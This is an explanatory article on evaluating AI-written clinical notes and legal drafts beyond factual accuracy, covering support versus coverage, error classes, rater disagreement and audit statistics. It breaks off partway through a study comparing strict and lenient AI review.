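# Evaluating AI-written clinical notes and legal drafts beyond factual accuracy

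## What a fact check tests in a clinical note or legal draft

Language models now write first drafts of clinical notes, case summaries, contract clauses, police reports and other documents that a professional then signs. People who evaluate these drafts usually begin with factual accuracy, comparing each statement in the text with a source, such as a transcript of the consultation. Software can now make that comparison about as reliably as an individual clinician. Because of how the check works, however, a draft can get a perfect score and still leave out an allergy, leave unclear who made a decision, or state a guess as a finding.

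### How the drafts come about

An ambient scribe is software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note from it. Most scribes work in two steps, according to *Clean SOAP* by Prescod and Tornroth (2024), who both work for the medical-records company Elation Health. Speech recognition turns the audio into a transcript, and a language model turns the transcript into a note. The note often follows the SOAP format, which has sections for what the patient reports (Subjective), what the clinician observes (Objective), the Assessment and the Plan. Some products also draft referral letters, attach clinical codes and fill in fields of the patient's record (NHS England, *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*). The clinician reads the draft, corrects it and signs it.

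The first step, transcription, must be faithful to what people said, while the second takes judgement about what belongs in the record and what can safely be left out. *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, makes this distinction.

Lawyers mainly use models to shorten a judgment or case file they supply, or to draft a clause for a deal they describe. For police reports, the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes three methods: the officer types in the facts, answers the system's questions aloud, or uploads a body-camera recording. Draft One, an Axon product that hundreds of US police departments use, uses the third method. The digital-rights group EFF reported in July 2025 that it works only from the recording's audio. It leaves bracketed gaps for the officer to fill in or delete. The report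 therefore omits anything the officer saw but nobody mentioned aloud, unless the officer types it in. These omissions matter because nearly all US convictions come from guilty pleas, so the police report is often the main account anyone uses to resolve a case (Fradella and White, 2026, *AI is writing police reports*).

### The procedure, step by step

A claim-level fact check tests whether a source supports each statement in a text. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced an influential version for chatbot-written biographies, with Wikipedia as the source. It splits each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences that each carry one piece of information, because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported material. The score is the fraction of atomic facts that the source supports.

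$$\text{support} = \frac{\text{claims in the document that the source supports}}{\text{all claims in the document}}$$

The ChatGPT of that time scored 58%.

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) built a clinical fact checker, *VeriFact*, and tested it on summaries of hospital stays for 100 patients. A language model first splits the summary into claims and the patient's other notes into facts, which the system stores in a searchable database. For each claim, the system retrieves the most relevant facts, up to 50 in the best configurations. The model then compares the claim with those facts and labels it Supported, Not Supported, or Not Addressed, which means the record has no information about the claim. A score sheet reports the share of claims with each label.

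One example concerns a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. Of 30 claims in the AI-written summary, the system marked 27 as Supported, two as Not Supported and one as Not Addressed. One of the failures, which a busy reader could easily miss, was a claim that doctors had intubated the man because of worsening septic shock. According to the nursing notes, he was intubated for a procedure.

On AI-written summaries, the system's verdicts matched the clinicians' consensus up to 92.7% of the time, while individual clinicians agreed with one another at most 88.5% of the time. Agreement fell to 34% on single-fact claims from these summaries that at least one of three clinicians had marked Not Supported. Some of that drop comes from the selection, which leaves out every claim that all three accepted. Still, whether a source supports a claim is often debatable for clinical text, contrary to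 what Min and colleagues had assumed.

### Support and coverage

The procedure starts from the document's claims and uses facts in the source only as evidence for or against them. If an allergy is in VeriFact's database but no claim in the summary touches on allergies, no search will retrieve it. Chung and colleagues list this among the system's limitations. Min and colleagues likewise acknowledged that a model could raise its score on their metric by writing fewer facts.

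To find what is missing, a reviewer has to start from the source, list the facts that matter, and look for each one in the document. This check measures the document's coverage of the source.

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{facts that matter and that the document records}}{\text{all facts in the source that matter}}$$

The two numbers can be far apart. In a hypothetical consultation, a woman sees her GP about stomach pain, and the conversation establishes ten facts that matter. The scribe's note makes six statements.

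| What the consultation establishes | What the note contains |
|---|---|
| She has had stomach pain for three weeks | "Three weeks of stomach pain." |
| She takes warfarin, a blood thinner, for an irregular heartbeat | "On warfarin for atrial fibrillation." |
| Last week's blood test showed mild anaemia | "Mild anaemia on last week's blood test." |
| The GP suspects a stomach ulcer and requests an endoscopy to find out | "Endoscopy requested for stomach ulcer." |
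| Her cardiologist, on the phone, decides to stop the warfarin | "It was decided to stop warfarin." |
| The GP books a follow-up for next week | "Follow-up booked for next week." |
| Penicillin once made her face swell | Nothing |
| She has taken ibuprofen every day for a month | Nothing |
| She took a double dose of warfarin by mistake twice last week | Nothing |
| The GP tells her to go to hospital if her stools turn black | Nothing |

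All six statements are true, so support is 6/6. Coverage is 6/10. Deleting any five of them would leave support at 100% (1/1) but lower coverage to 1/10.

The missing allergy is the most dangerous gap. If the endoscopy finds an ulcer, the antibiotics doctors commonly prescribe include amoxicillin, a penicillin, and the next prescriber may have only this note to rely on.

Two more defects are in the wording, and coverage also misses them because it counts both facts as recorded. The line about warfarin does not record who made the decision. The line about the endoscopy is true, since the GP did request one with an ulcer in mind, but a reader who was not in the room will probably take the ulcer as established. Whether a fact check catches this depends on how it splits the sentence. If it keeps "endoscopy requested for stomach ulcer" whole, the claim passes. If it also extracts "the patient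 has a stomach ulcer", that claim should fail, and support for the same note falls to 6/7.

Technical papers call the two directions factual precision and factual recall, but one common definition of recall is weaker than coverage. *FactReasoner* (2025) defines recall using a number K, the count of supported claims at which a text earns full marks. With K set to ten, the invented note scores 6/10, which looks right, but a note with six true remarks about the patient's journey to the surgery would score the same. Coverage needs a list of the particular facts the note should contain, and somebody has to draw up that list, because *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found that language models that simply look for problems in a note detect omissions at close to chance.

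Flaws in contracts are even harder for a fact check to catch. In *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, Narayanan and Singh (2026) tested four models on contract drafting. One of the resulting clauses capped a provider's liability at the fees paid under the agreement, with no exceptions for fraud, breach of confidentiality or infringement of intellectual property. Read literally, the cap would protect a provider who had defrauded the customer, and the missing exceptions also make the clause harder to enforce. A fact check would miss these flaws because the clause contains no false statement. It sets a rule for the future, so there is no transcript to compare it with.

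### Four classes of error

In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) sorted errors in draft notes from two commercial scribes into four classes, which later auditors have also used.

An omission is information that the source establishes and the document should have included but did not. One draft note recorded an ear examination without specifying left or right. An addition is content that the source does not support, such as a drug for flare-ups in a patient who had not mentioned any. A wrong output misstates something in the source. One note linked the contrast agent (a substance that makes tissue show up on a scan) to the wrong test. Irrelevant or misplaced text is correct but does not belong where it appears, such as a lengthy passage on steroid injections that had no bearing on the visit.

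Of these errors, a fact check is designed to catch wrong outputs, which it should label Not Supported, and additions, which it should label Not Addressed. Irrelevant text passes if it is true, and it raises a flawed note's score because each true statement adds a supported claim. A fact check misses omissions because they leave no claim to check. Omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors in the published audits compared in *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). Biro and colleagues suspected that human reviewers would also find omissions hardest to spot, because reviewers have to recall the conversation to notice one, but can recognise a wrong statement on the page. Their study did not test this explanation.

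The classes are not sharply defined. A document for patients, for example, needs some explanations that are absent from the source. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, a study of plain-language versions of cancer specialists' recommendations, argues that an error scheme which penalises every such addition would mark good documents down. Under that scheme, a sentence explaining what a biopsy is would count as an error.

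### Who acted, who observed, who answers

"Responsibility" in these documents covers three separate matters, and a text can be clear on one while it obscures another.

"It was decided to stop warfarin" is an agentless passive, a passive clause that does not name who acted. A doctor who later wants to restart the drug cannot tell from the note that the cardiologist is the person to ring. If the patient has a stroke in the meantime, the note will not help an inquiry establish who made the decision.

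Who said or observed something affects how strong it is as evidence. In one telephone consultation in the audit by Fox and colleagues, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient but could not. The scribe's note still included a physical-examination section describing the rash. In another case, the scribe listed a temperature the patient had taken at home among the vital signs, as an observed measurement, and garbled the value to 13.7°C. A patient and a clinician can describe a rash in the same words, so a check that matches content alone may well mark the claim as supported, and the next doctor will trust it more than they should.

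Rules and signatures mostly determine who is responsible for the document. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes the user of the scribe "responsible and accountable" for the accuracy of what goes into the record, and requires them to check the output every time. A model closing line for letters names the professional who reviewed the text as the person who takes responsibility for it. California's SB 524, as reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, requires officers to verify by signature that they reviewed an AI-assisted police report and that its facts are true and correct. Review can also affect whether a tool is regulated. In England, some scribes that only transcribe and summarise for a clinician to check now fall outside medical-device regulation, according to NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice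 technology products*.

A signature establishes who is responsible for the text, but not whether what people said supports it or whether it leaves out something important. The GP can sign the invented note in good faith even though it omits the cardiologist. Later correction may also be difficult, because NHS England allows organisations to delete the recording and transcript after sign-off, unless they need them to monitor the tool. After that, nobody can compare the note with what people said. California requires police agencies to keep the first AI draft for as long as the report itself, which preserves evidence of what the officer changed but doesn't replace the recording.

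### Register and hedging

Register is the variety of language suited to a setting, including its vocabulary, formality and sentence form. Clinical notes use clipped phrases and abbreviations, while contracts use defined terms and "shall". A letter to a patient needs everyday words. If it were written in clinical shorthand, it could be entirely accurate but of little use to the patient.

Gaps can also be easy to miss when a draft is in the right register. Clinical writing ordinarily uses the passive without naming who acted, so a reader has no particular reason to ask who decided when they see "it was decided". Narayanan and Singh give the legal example of a clause that required "commercially reasonable safeguards" for customer information. A lawyer would find the phrase familiar, but the clause could still lack a measurable security standard, a duty to notify the customer of a breach and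 a procedure for responding to one.

Hedging is wording that marks uncertainty, such as "possible" or "cannot rule out". Dropping a hedge changes what a reader believes, even if every noun stays the same. Fox and colleagues found a consultation in which the doctor tells the patient "i think you've got a little contusion", but the note records a definite diagnosis. A clinician wrote that note, so the fault is not unique to AI. The note also belonged to a public collection that researchers use as a standard for judging AI notes, so comparing AI notes with human ones will not always expose the fault.

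Hedges are also hard to fact-check because clinicians sometimes write their doubts as questions, which are neither true nor false. When Chung and colleagues split human-written summaries by sentence, 19.8% of the pieces were not valid claims, mostly because they were incomplete or vague. Having a language model rewrite the text as simple statements cut that to 0.4%. But the rewriting could also turn "ulcer?" into "the patient has an ulcer" before any comparison with the source.

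### Why every omission count involves a judgement

A concise document has to leave things out. A note that repeated the whole consultation would omit nothing, but a reader could easily miss an allergy recorded on its fourth page. Prescod and Tornroth print two notes of one consultation about neck pain after a series of car crashes, and treat the choice between them as a matter of the physician's taste. Only the longer, narrative note records the patient's earlier surgery, and only the bulleted note records a plan to refer the patient to physical therapy and pain medicine. If a reviewer scored both notes against an answer key (a record of what a document should contain) that listed both facts, the reviewer would find an omission in each.

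Most definitions of omission therefore cover only important information. Biro and colleagues count only missing "key information". *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a 2025 study of hospital discharge instructions, restricts the term to clinically salient information needed for safe and effective care. Both definitions are sensible, but someone still has to decide which information qualifies.

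Judgments about which details are important are inconsistent without written rules. Fox and colleagues measured how well two leading language models agreed when grading the importance of the same details. Without a written rubric, kappa was 0.177, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With a rubric, it was 0.662, but that figure comes from a different pair of models and a different set of details, so the rubric may not explain the whole difference.

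Choosing the ten facts in the invented consultation is a similar judgement. If a reviewer regarded the warning about black stools as routine advice and removed it, coverage would rise to 6/9. If a reviewer thought the note should also record that the patient lives alone and that her father died of a stomach bleed, coverage would fall to 6/12. Support would stay at 6/6 in either case.

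## Expert audits of AI-written clinical notes

Most evidence on the quality of AI-written notes comes from audits, in which clinicians read and judge a set of notes. Some auditors rate each note as a whole on a scale, while others count its errors. Ratings make it easy to compare AI notes with human-written ones and cover qualities such as clear organisation, but a low rating doesn't show which fact is missing. Auditors can identify missing facts by counting errors, provided they have decided what qualifies as an error and what to divide the total by.

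### The PDQI-9 and its raters

The usual scale is the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, or PDQI-9. A rater gives the note 1 to 5 points on each of nine qualities, for a maximum of 45: up to date, accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct, synthesised (it reflects an understanding of the patient and a plan) and internally consistent. Researchers who study AI scribes usually drop "up to date" and add items such as freedom from hallucination (content the model made up), so the maximum score varies between studies.

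A note that omits an allergy should lose points for thoroughness, but the omission need not affect the other eight items. If the note loses two points and is otherwise perfect, it still scores 43 out of 45. No item covers who made a decision.

Notes with many errors can score well. In *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, Verma, Bains and colleagues had two models write notes of simulated ward rounds and checked each note against a list of clinical elements. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 69% of the elements right and the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 80%. Their notes scored 35.8 and 38.3 out of 45 on the PDQI-9. The physicians who checked the notes thought most of the errors would do little or no harm, which may be why the scores were high.

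The bigger problem is that raters often disagree. The scale's developers reported good agreement in 2012, with an intraclass correlation of 0.83, where 1 is perfect. That test used only nine inpatient notes from three charts, according to Swanson and Gupta's *One score, nine dimensions, zero signal*, a white paper from the scribe company Suki.

Agreement was far worse at an emergency department in Melbourne, where pairs of experienced staff scored 217 notes that doctors had written alone or with a human scribe. The correlation between the two raters' totals was only 0.07. One note got 18 out of 45 from one rater and 41 from the other. All nine raters also scored four notes that the researchers had picked as examples of good or poor quality, and their scores did not reliably separate the good notes from the poor ones.

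Agreement was little better when the researchers asked a yes-or-no question about whether a note omitted anything. The two raters agreed on 55% of notes. They reported omissions in a little over 40% of notes, and at that rate two people answering at random would agree about 51% of the time. Training might have helped, since these raters had none. They also spent two to four minutes on each note, while the developers' raters spent seven to ten and could consult the patient's whole chart.

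High average scores can hide this kind of disagreement. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* (Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), junior doctors scored AI summaries of 31 phone calls about suspected heart attacks. The mean score was 4.6 out of 5, and the two raters of each summary gave identical scores 62% of the time. But raters will often match by chance when nearly every score is a 4 or a 5, and weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, averaged only 0.19.

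One of those doctors gave the lower average score on four of the five most disputed summaries. The same doctor left very thorough comments, most often about timing, unsupported inferences and missing information that could change treatment. This doctor may have given lower scores because they read the most carefully, in which case averaging the scores dilutes the best evidence of omissions.

The choice of statistic matters too. Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, a study of Suki's own scribe, reported mostly high agreement on a modified PDQI-9. They used this measure:

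$$r_{WG} = 1 - \frac{\text{observed variance of the ratings}}{\text{variance if raters chose at random}}$$

On a five-point scale, scores chosen at random have a variance of 2. If one rater gives a 4 and the other a 5, the observed variance is 0.5, and $r_{WG}$ is 0.75. Palm and colleagues treat anything above 0.7 as high agreement, so two raters could differ by a point on every item of every note and their agreement would still count as high. When Swanson and Gupta later used the PDQI-9 on 84 paired notes, they concluded that raters could not agree on what counted as a hallucination and that even the accuracy scores were unreliable.

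### Two studies with opposite results

In April 2026, Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the US Veterans Health Administration published a comparison of AI and human notes. They gave recordings of five simulated primary-care visits to 11 AI scribe tools and 18 clinicians, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing which ones AI had written. Human notes scored higher in all five cases.

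Memon, Brand and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, got the opposite result in hospital outpatient clinics on Australia's Gold Coast. They ran an AI scribe silently during appointments and compared its drafts with the notes the clinicians wrote as usual. The AI drafts scored an average of 37.06 out of 40, and the clinicians' notes averaged 34.6.

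| | Veterans Health Administration | Gold Coast |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Five simulated primary-care visits | 18 real outpatient appointments |
| Raters | 30 blinded raters, six for each note | One senior clinician on the project team |
| Human notes | Written from the recording | Clinicians' usual notes of their own appointments |
| AI notes | From 11 scribes | From one scribe |
| Scale | 10 items, maximum 50 | 8 items, maximum 40 |
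| Higher score | Human notes, in all five cases | AI notes, by 2.5 points on average |

Poor audio may account for part of the difference. According to NEJM Clinician, two of the simulated visits included accented speech, one had background noise, and in another the patient and clinician wore masks. The gap was largest for the noisy visit, which was about back pain. Human notes scored 43.8 and AI notes 20.3, according to a news report that Awesome Capital (2026) reposted. Human notes also did significantly better in two other cases, including one about chest pain. Noise is a fair test, because clinics are noisy and the human note-takers coped with the same recording. But because only one visit was noisy, nobody can separate the effect of the noise from the effect of the case.

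The comparison notes probably affect the results too. Reddy's AI notes trailed the human notes most on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness, by more than a point each (HealthDay, 2026). In the Gold Coast study, the AI drafts gained most over the clinicians' notes on organisation and thoroughness, but scored slightly lower on accuracy. Busy clinicians write short notes, and one doctor told Memon and colleagues that notes made with the scribe were more extensive than the doctor's usual ones. Reddy's note-takers set a higher standard because they worked from a recording and had no other patients to see.

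But that can't be the whole explanation. The physicians who wrote the comparison notes for Palm and colleagues also worked from recordings, of 97 real visits, and their notes scored only slightly higher than the AI scribe's (4.25 against 4.20 out of 5). The AI notes were more thorough (4.22 against 3.80) but much less succinct (3.72 against 4.40), and reviewers preferred them overall, by 47% to 39%. The study excluded recordings too poor to transcribe and used only one physician per specialty to write the human notes. In obstetrics and gynaecology, one reviewer preferred the human note 88% of the time, perhaps just because the physician who wrote those notes was a good writer.

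Scribes also differ from one another. In *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties*, 82 respondents rated AI notes highest for succinctness and lowest for thoroughness, the reverse of the pattern at Suki. Reddy's contracts with the vendors barred conclusions about individual products, so the averages could hide a good scribe among the 11.

Reddy's result deserves more weight than the conflicting one from the Gold Coast. The Gold Coast comparison relied on one person's ratings of 18 pairs of notes, and the rater evidently knew which notes were the AI's, since only those received scores for hallucination and bias. In Melbourne, two raters could differ by 23 points on the same note, so a 2.5-point lead from a single rater is weak evidence. In Reddy's study, the 11 scribes did worse on average than clinicians given the same five recordings, and much worse on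 a noisy one. Neither Reddy's study nor the Gold Coast comparison assessed drafts that a clinician had corrected. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow at Oregon Health & Science University, told Federal Practitioner that there was no research on the edited note that goes into the chart.

### Error counts and what they are a share of

Biro and colleagues turned 11 real consultations into scripts. A researcher playing the patient and a medical resident playing the doctor read each script aloud to two commercial AI scribes, and the residents then checked the 44 draft notes for errors. They found 127 errors in 31 of the drafts. Omissions made up 83% of the errors from one scribe and 54% of those from the other.

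Product B omitted fewer facts, 1.5 per draft against product A's 2.5. But omissions were also a smaller percentage of its errors because it made more errors of other kinds, 28 against 11. A vendor could therefore lower this percentage by adding false statements to its notes. If product B had made only 11 errors of other kinds, omissions would have been 75% of its errors, even with the same facts missing.

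In 2025, Anderson and colleagues tested five AI scribes on 14 simulated visits. Federal Practitioner reports that they found an average of 3.0 errors per case that could cause moderate to severe harm. *Ambient AI in Medicine*, a blog post by the medical-records vendor Praxis EMR, gives a range of 0 to 21 such errors per case and a mean error rate of 26.3%. Only 35.8% of the elements that the scribes reported correctly were correct on all five platforms. A hospital therefore can't assume that an audit of one scribe applies to another.

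*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports rates that look far more reassuring. Clinicians reviewed 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes from 18 experimental set-ups. They judged that 1.47% of the note sentences were hallucinated and that the notes omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. Asgari and colleagues work for Tortus, a company that sells an AI scribe, but the rates are low in large part because they are calculated per sentence.

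To see why, suppose an auditor checks ten notes of 20 sentences each against ten transcripts of 100 sentences each. The auditor finds eight omissions of one transcript sentence each, spread across four notes. Two other notes each contain one hallucinated sentence.

| Share of | Omissions | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 8/10 = 80% | 2/10 = 20% |
| Notes | 4/10 = 40% | 2/10 = 20% |
| Sentences | 8/1,000 in the transcripts = 0.8% | 2/200 in the notes = 1% |

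All six percentages describe the same ten notes. Omissions are four times as common as hallucinations as a share of errors, but they look slightly rarer as a share of sentences. This is because omissions are measured against the sentences in the transcript, which is much longer than the note and includes a lot of small talk that doesn't belong in the record. For the same reason, Asgari's 1.47% and 3.45% can't be compared even with each other.

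Now take the 1.47% and convert it into a share of notes. If a note has 20 sentences, and each has the same independent chance of being hallucinated, the chance that the note contains at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0147)^{20} \approx 0.26$$

That is about 26% of notes, not far from the 31% of AI notes in which Palm and colleagues' reviewers found hallucinations. Comparing 1.47% directly with 31% would make one scribe look some 20 times worse than the other. The share of notes would be lower than 26% if hallucinations cluster in a few notes, and higher if notes run longer. Likewise, a scribe that omits 3.45% of a 100-sentence transcript loses three or four sentences per consultation, while Biro's residents found an average of two omissions per draft.

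| Study | Result | Share of |
|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 83% and 54% omissions | All errors made by each product |
| Biro and colleagues | 70% with any error | Draft notes |
| Palm and colleagues | 31% with hallucinations | AI notes |
| Asgari and colleagues | 1.47% hallucinated | Sentences in the notes |
| Asgari and colleagues | 3.45% omitted | Sentences in the transcripts |
| Verma and colleagues | 15.5% omitted | Clinical elements on a prepared list |

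Verma's unit comes closest to measuring coverage, since the list contains only things that matter, plus any unsupported statements the models added. But it gives every element equal weight, so a missing allergy counts the same as a missing appointment date.

Comparisons within a study are more reliable. Using the same recordings and the same question, Palm's reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of the AI-written notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. That difference is informative even if the reviewers used the term "hallucination" loosely. Asgari and colleagues state that they reduced major errors below previously reported human rates, but that comparison holds only if the earlier studies defined and counted errors in the same way.

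### When physicians rate their own drafts

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, put the questions to the physicians who had seen the patients. In July and August 2024, 31 volunteers at UC Davis Health, a hospital system in California, used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes. The researchers asked each volunteer to assess 20 drafts, but most assessed fewer, for a total of 356.

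The physician used the form to check the draft for four kinds of error: omission of anything the physician would have included without the AI, made-up information, misuse of something people had really said (which the researchers called an accidental inclusion), and bias against a group of patients. For each error, the physician rated the risk if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

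| Type of error | Drafts affected | Drafts where the risk was 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Omissions were the most common type of error, but physicians rated 22% of hallucinations as dangerous, compared with 11% of omissions. The 23 dangerous errors in the table came from 19 drafts (5.3%), because some drafts had more than one. Taylor and colleagues describe the other 94.7% as free from significant errors.

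Errors rated 3 or lower on the risk scale do not count as "significant" in the headline figure, which is a high bar. Only 68% of drafts raised no concern at all. Another 95 drafts, more than a quarter of the total, had errors but none rated above 3. The errors rated 3 included a false statement that a patient was on methadone and the omission of a discussion about home safety and assisted living.

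In the abstract of the preprint, Taylor and colleagues had reported that "over 80%" of drafts were free from significant errors and only 2.5% had errors at level 4 or 5. The rates of omissions, hallucinations and accidental inclusions were the same as in the published article, so the ratings probably did not change. The 2.5% matches the nine drafts with dangerous hallucinations and seems to leave out the other types of error. Including them brings the figure to 5.3%.

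The "over 80%" figure is harder to trace. It could be the 82% of drafts without an omission, or the share with nothing rated level 3 or above, which would be at least 84% on the published ratings. It can't be the share without an error at level 4 or 5, because that was 97.5% by the preprint's own figure. Under either possible reading, the reported share of dangerous drafts doubled between the two versions while the reassuring headline figure rose by more than ten points, apparently because "significant" was defined more narrowly in the later version.

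Physicians often saw little risk in errors about who said what. One draft attributed a clinician's statement about dosage to a parent, and the physician rated the risk 0. Another attributed a clinician's comment about a side effect to the patient, and received a 1. A physician who remembers the conversation would not be misled by such a note, but the next doctor might read the second one as a report that the patient had suffered the side effect.

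The count of errors is also low, at 142 in 356 drafts, or 0.4 per draft, while Biro's residents found 2.9 per draft. One reason is that the form recorded each type of error at most once per draft. The physicians were also volunteers and early adopters who filled in the form during their working day, taking a median of 38 seconds. Biro's residents had just read the script aloud and were looking for mistakes.

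The scribe's vendor supplied separate figures on editing for 960 of the notes. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) unchanged. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Taylor and colleagues did not match these figures to the ratings, so the 143 unchanged notes may have been good drafts, or drafts that nobody read closely. If omissions were as common in these notes as in the rated drafts, about 26 of them went into the record with something missing.

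### Facts the raters had no way to check

A rater who sees only the note can judge how well it is organised but can't tell whether it omits something the patient said, such as a mention of penicillin. One of the Melbourne raters gave every note a 4 for accuracy because they had attended none of the consultations. Fluent text makes the problem worse because it can hide omissions. Maxim Topaz, who researches AI and nursing at Columbia University, told Federal Practitioner that AI scribes tend to "fill gaps with plausible-sounding language".

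Giving raters the recording or transcript helps, but it limits the audit to what people said aloud. If a doctor feels a lump but says nothing to avoid alarming the patient, meaning to write it down later, the scribe's draft will not mention it, and an auditor with a perfect transcript will find nothing missing. One consultant on the Gold Coast told Memon and colleagues that patients hear only the general outline of a scan report, while their GP would want the precise terms. Another doctor still had to add parts of the note by hand.

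Memon and colleagues reproduce one such correction. The scribe's plan for a patient awaiting bowel surgery included advice to avoid antibiotics unless absolutely necessary. The clinician kept that line and added that the patient should continue taking amoxicillin every day until the operation. Without the addition, another doctor could reasonably have read the plan as a reason to stop the drug.

The human note-takers in Reddy's and Palm's studies also worked from recordings, so they missed unspoken findings, as the AI scribes did. A clinician who had examined the patient could have recorded those findings, so both studies may understate how good a human note can be.

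Even a record of what people said can mislead an auditor. The Gold Coast rater relied on the scribe system's own transcript, so a drug name transcribed wrongly could appear in both the transcript and the draft. Rabotin (2026) found that scribes carried interpreters' mistakes into the notes of simulated English and Spanish consultations. If an interpreter turns "twice a day" into "twice a week" in English, a note that repeats the error will still match the English half of the conversation.

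Physicians who rate their own drafts know what they saw and felt, although the physicians in Taylor's study had to remember it, typically for about four hours. Taylor's form also defined omissions more broadly, as anything the physician would have written without the AI, so an unspoken finding such as the lump would count as one if the draft left it out. It would not count under Asgari's definition, which starts from the sentences in the transcript.

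## Experiments that change the review standard

The review standard is the rule an auditor uses to decide what counts as an error. Published audits also differ in their scribes, consultations and reviewers, so comparing them can't show how much the standard matters. In 2026, three research teams each kept its notes the same and changed how it judged them. In each case, the headline error rate changed by a factor of 3.5 to 4.

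### A census of three scribes

The most detailed of these studies is the census by Fox and colleagues, who ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In 57 of the consultations, real UK clinicians saw actors playing patients. Another 45 were simulated US visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40. Scribes B and C listened to replayed audio. Scribe A received the transcript and wrote two notes per consultation, each using a different template. The scribes produced 565 notes in total.

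AI models then searched for errors in three steps:

1. Claude Opus 5 went through each note 12 times, 11 times for a particular kind of failure and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors.
2. The same model rated each candidate's importance. The researchers dropped those it rated low, which left 5,898.
3. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each read the full note and transcript and tried to refute every remaining candidate. When they disagreed, a third model, GPT-5.4, decided.

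Only 618 candidates survived, about one in ten. They came from 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total. The 618 include many repeats, because several searches could turn up the same error. The main estimate is about 265 distinct errors, though a cruder method of matching duplicates gave between 352 and 529. Repeats don't affect the share of notes, so 31.3% is the safer figure to quote.

In 30 of the consultations they wrote, the researchers had planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. These details did not account for the result, since notes of those consultations had a failure rate of 18.3%, while notes of the UK consultations had the highest rate, at 43.4%.

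### What the scribes got wrong

Six types of failure account for 375 of the 618 findings.

| Type of failure | Findings | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies or medication missing or wrong | 111 | 33 | The doctor specifies up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day. The note says 500 mg up to four times a day, which is half the dose. |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | The patient's name is inaudible. The note calls them "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. |
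| Diagnosis dropped | 53 | 22 | The doctor tells the patient it looks like gastroenteritis. The note has the advice but no diagnosis. |
| Vague timing turned into a date | 44 | 17 | The patient says "yesterday". The note gives a calendar date. |
| History written up as an examination | 42 | 10 | The consultation is by telephone. The note has examination findings. |
| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | 11 | The patient still has to book an ECG. The note says the clinic performed it that day. |

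The first group includes some of the most dangerous errors. One patient with chest pain answered the allergy question inaudibly, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy. Doctors give aspirin when they suspect a heart attack, so the next doctor might withhold it needlessly. In another note, ibuprofen for menstrual cramps became nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned.

Only scribe A dropped diagnoses, and it did so in both of its templates, so the fault probably lies in that product's note format. Scribes B and C recorded the examinations that never happened. Fox and colleagues give no rate for these false records because they don't know how many of the other consultations were by telephone.

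Some errors repeat words that someone did say. In one consultation, the doctor proposed a thumb spica (a type of splint), then immediately corrected himself or herself: "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Scribe A's note recorded "Thumb spica applied". A fact check that searched the transcript for "thumb spica" would find a match. In another case, a doctor asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, and the note recorded that the patient had received this advice during the current visit.

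### Names and dates that a patient record could supply

In a hospital or surgery, a scribe can often take the patient's name, sex and date of visit from the medical record. The scribes in the census had no such record, so the study may have made them more likely to invent these details. To see how much this mattered, Fox and colleagues recalculated the rate, first without the invented identities and then without the invented dates too.

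Without the invented identities, the share of notes with a failure fell from 31.3% to 27.3%. Without the dates as well, it fell to 24.8%. The two types make up 22% of all findings, but only 37 of the 177 flagged notes had nothing else wrong with them:

$$\frac{177 - 37}{565} \approx 24.8\%$$

The 24.8% is not a forecast for scribes with access to records, because a record listing the patient's drugs might also prevent some medication errors, and a scribe with a record could still get a name wrong. Dates are a weaker case than names, because a scribe given the date of the visit can legitimately work out what "yesterday" means.

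The recalculation also changed which scribe looked worst. Scribe C's rate fell from 42.3% of notes to 30.3%, and scribe B's from 40.4% to 31.9%. The difference between the two is too small to rank them under either count.

### The same candidates under a strict and a lenient instruction

For the central experiment, Fox and colleagues sampled 115 notes with a total of 1,295 candidate errors. Claude Opus 5 had already judged these candidates under a strict instruction. The researchers had it judge them again under a lenient one, keeping the notes, transcripts and settings the same.

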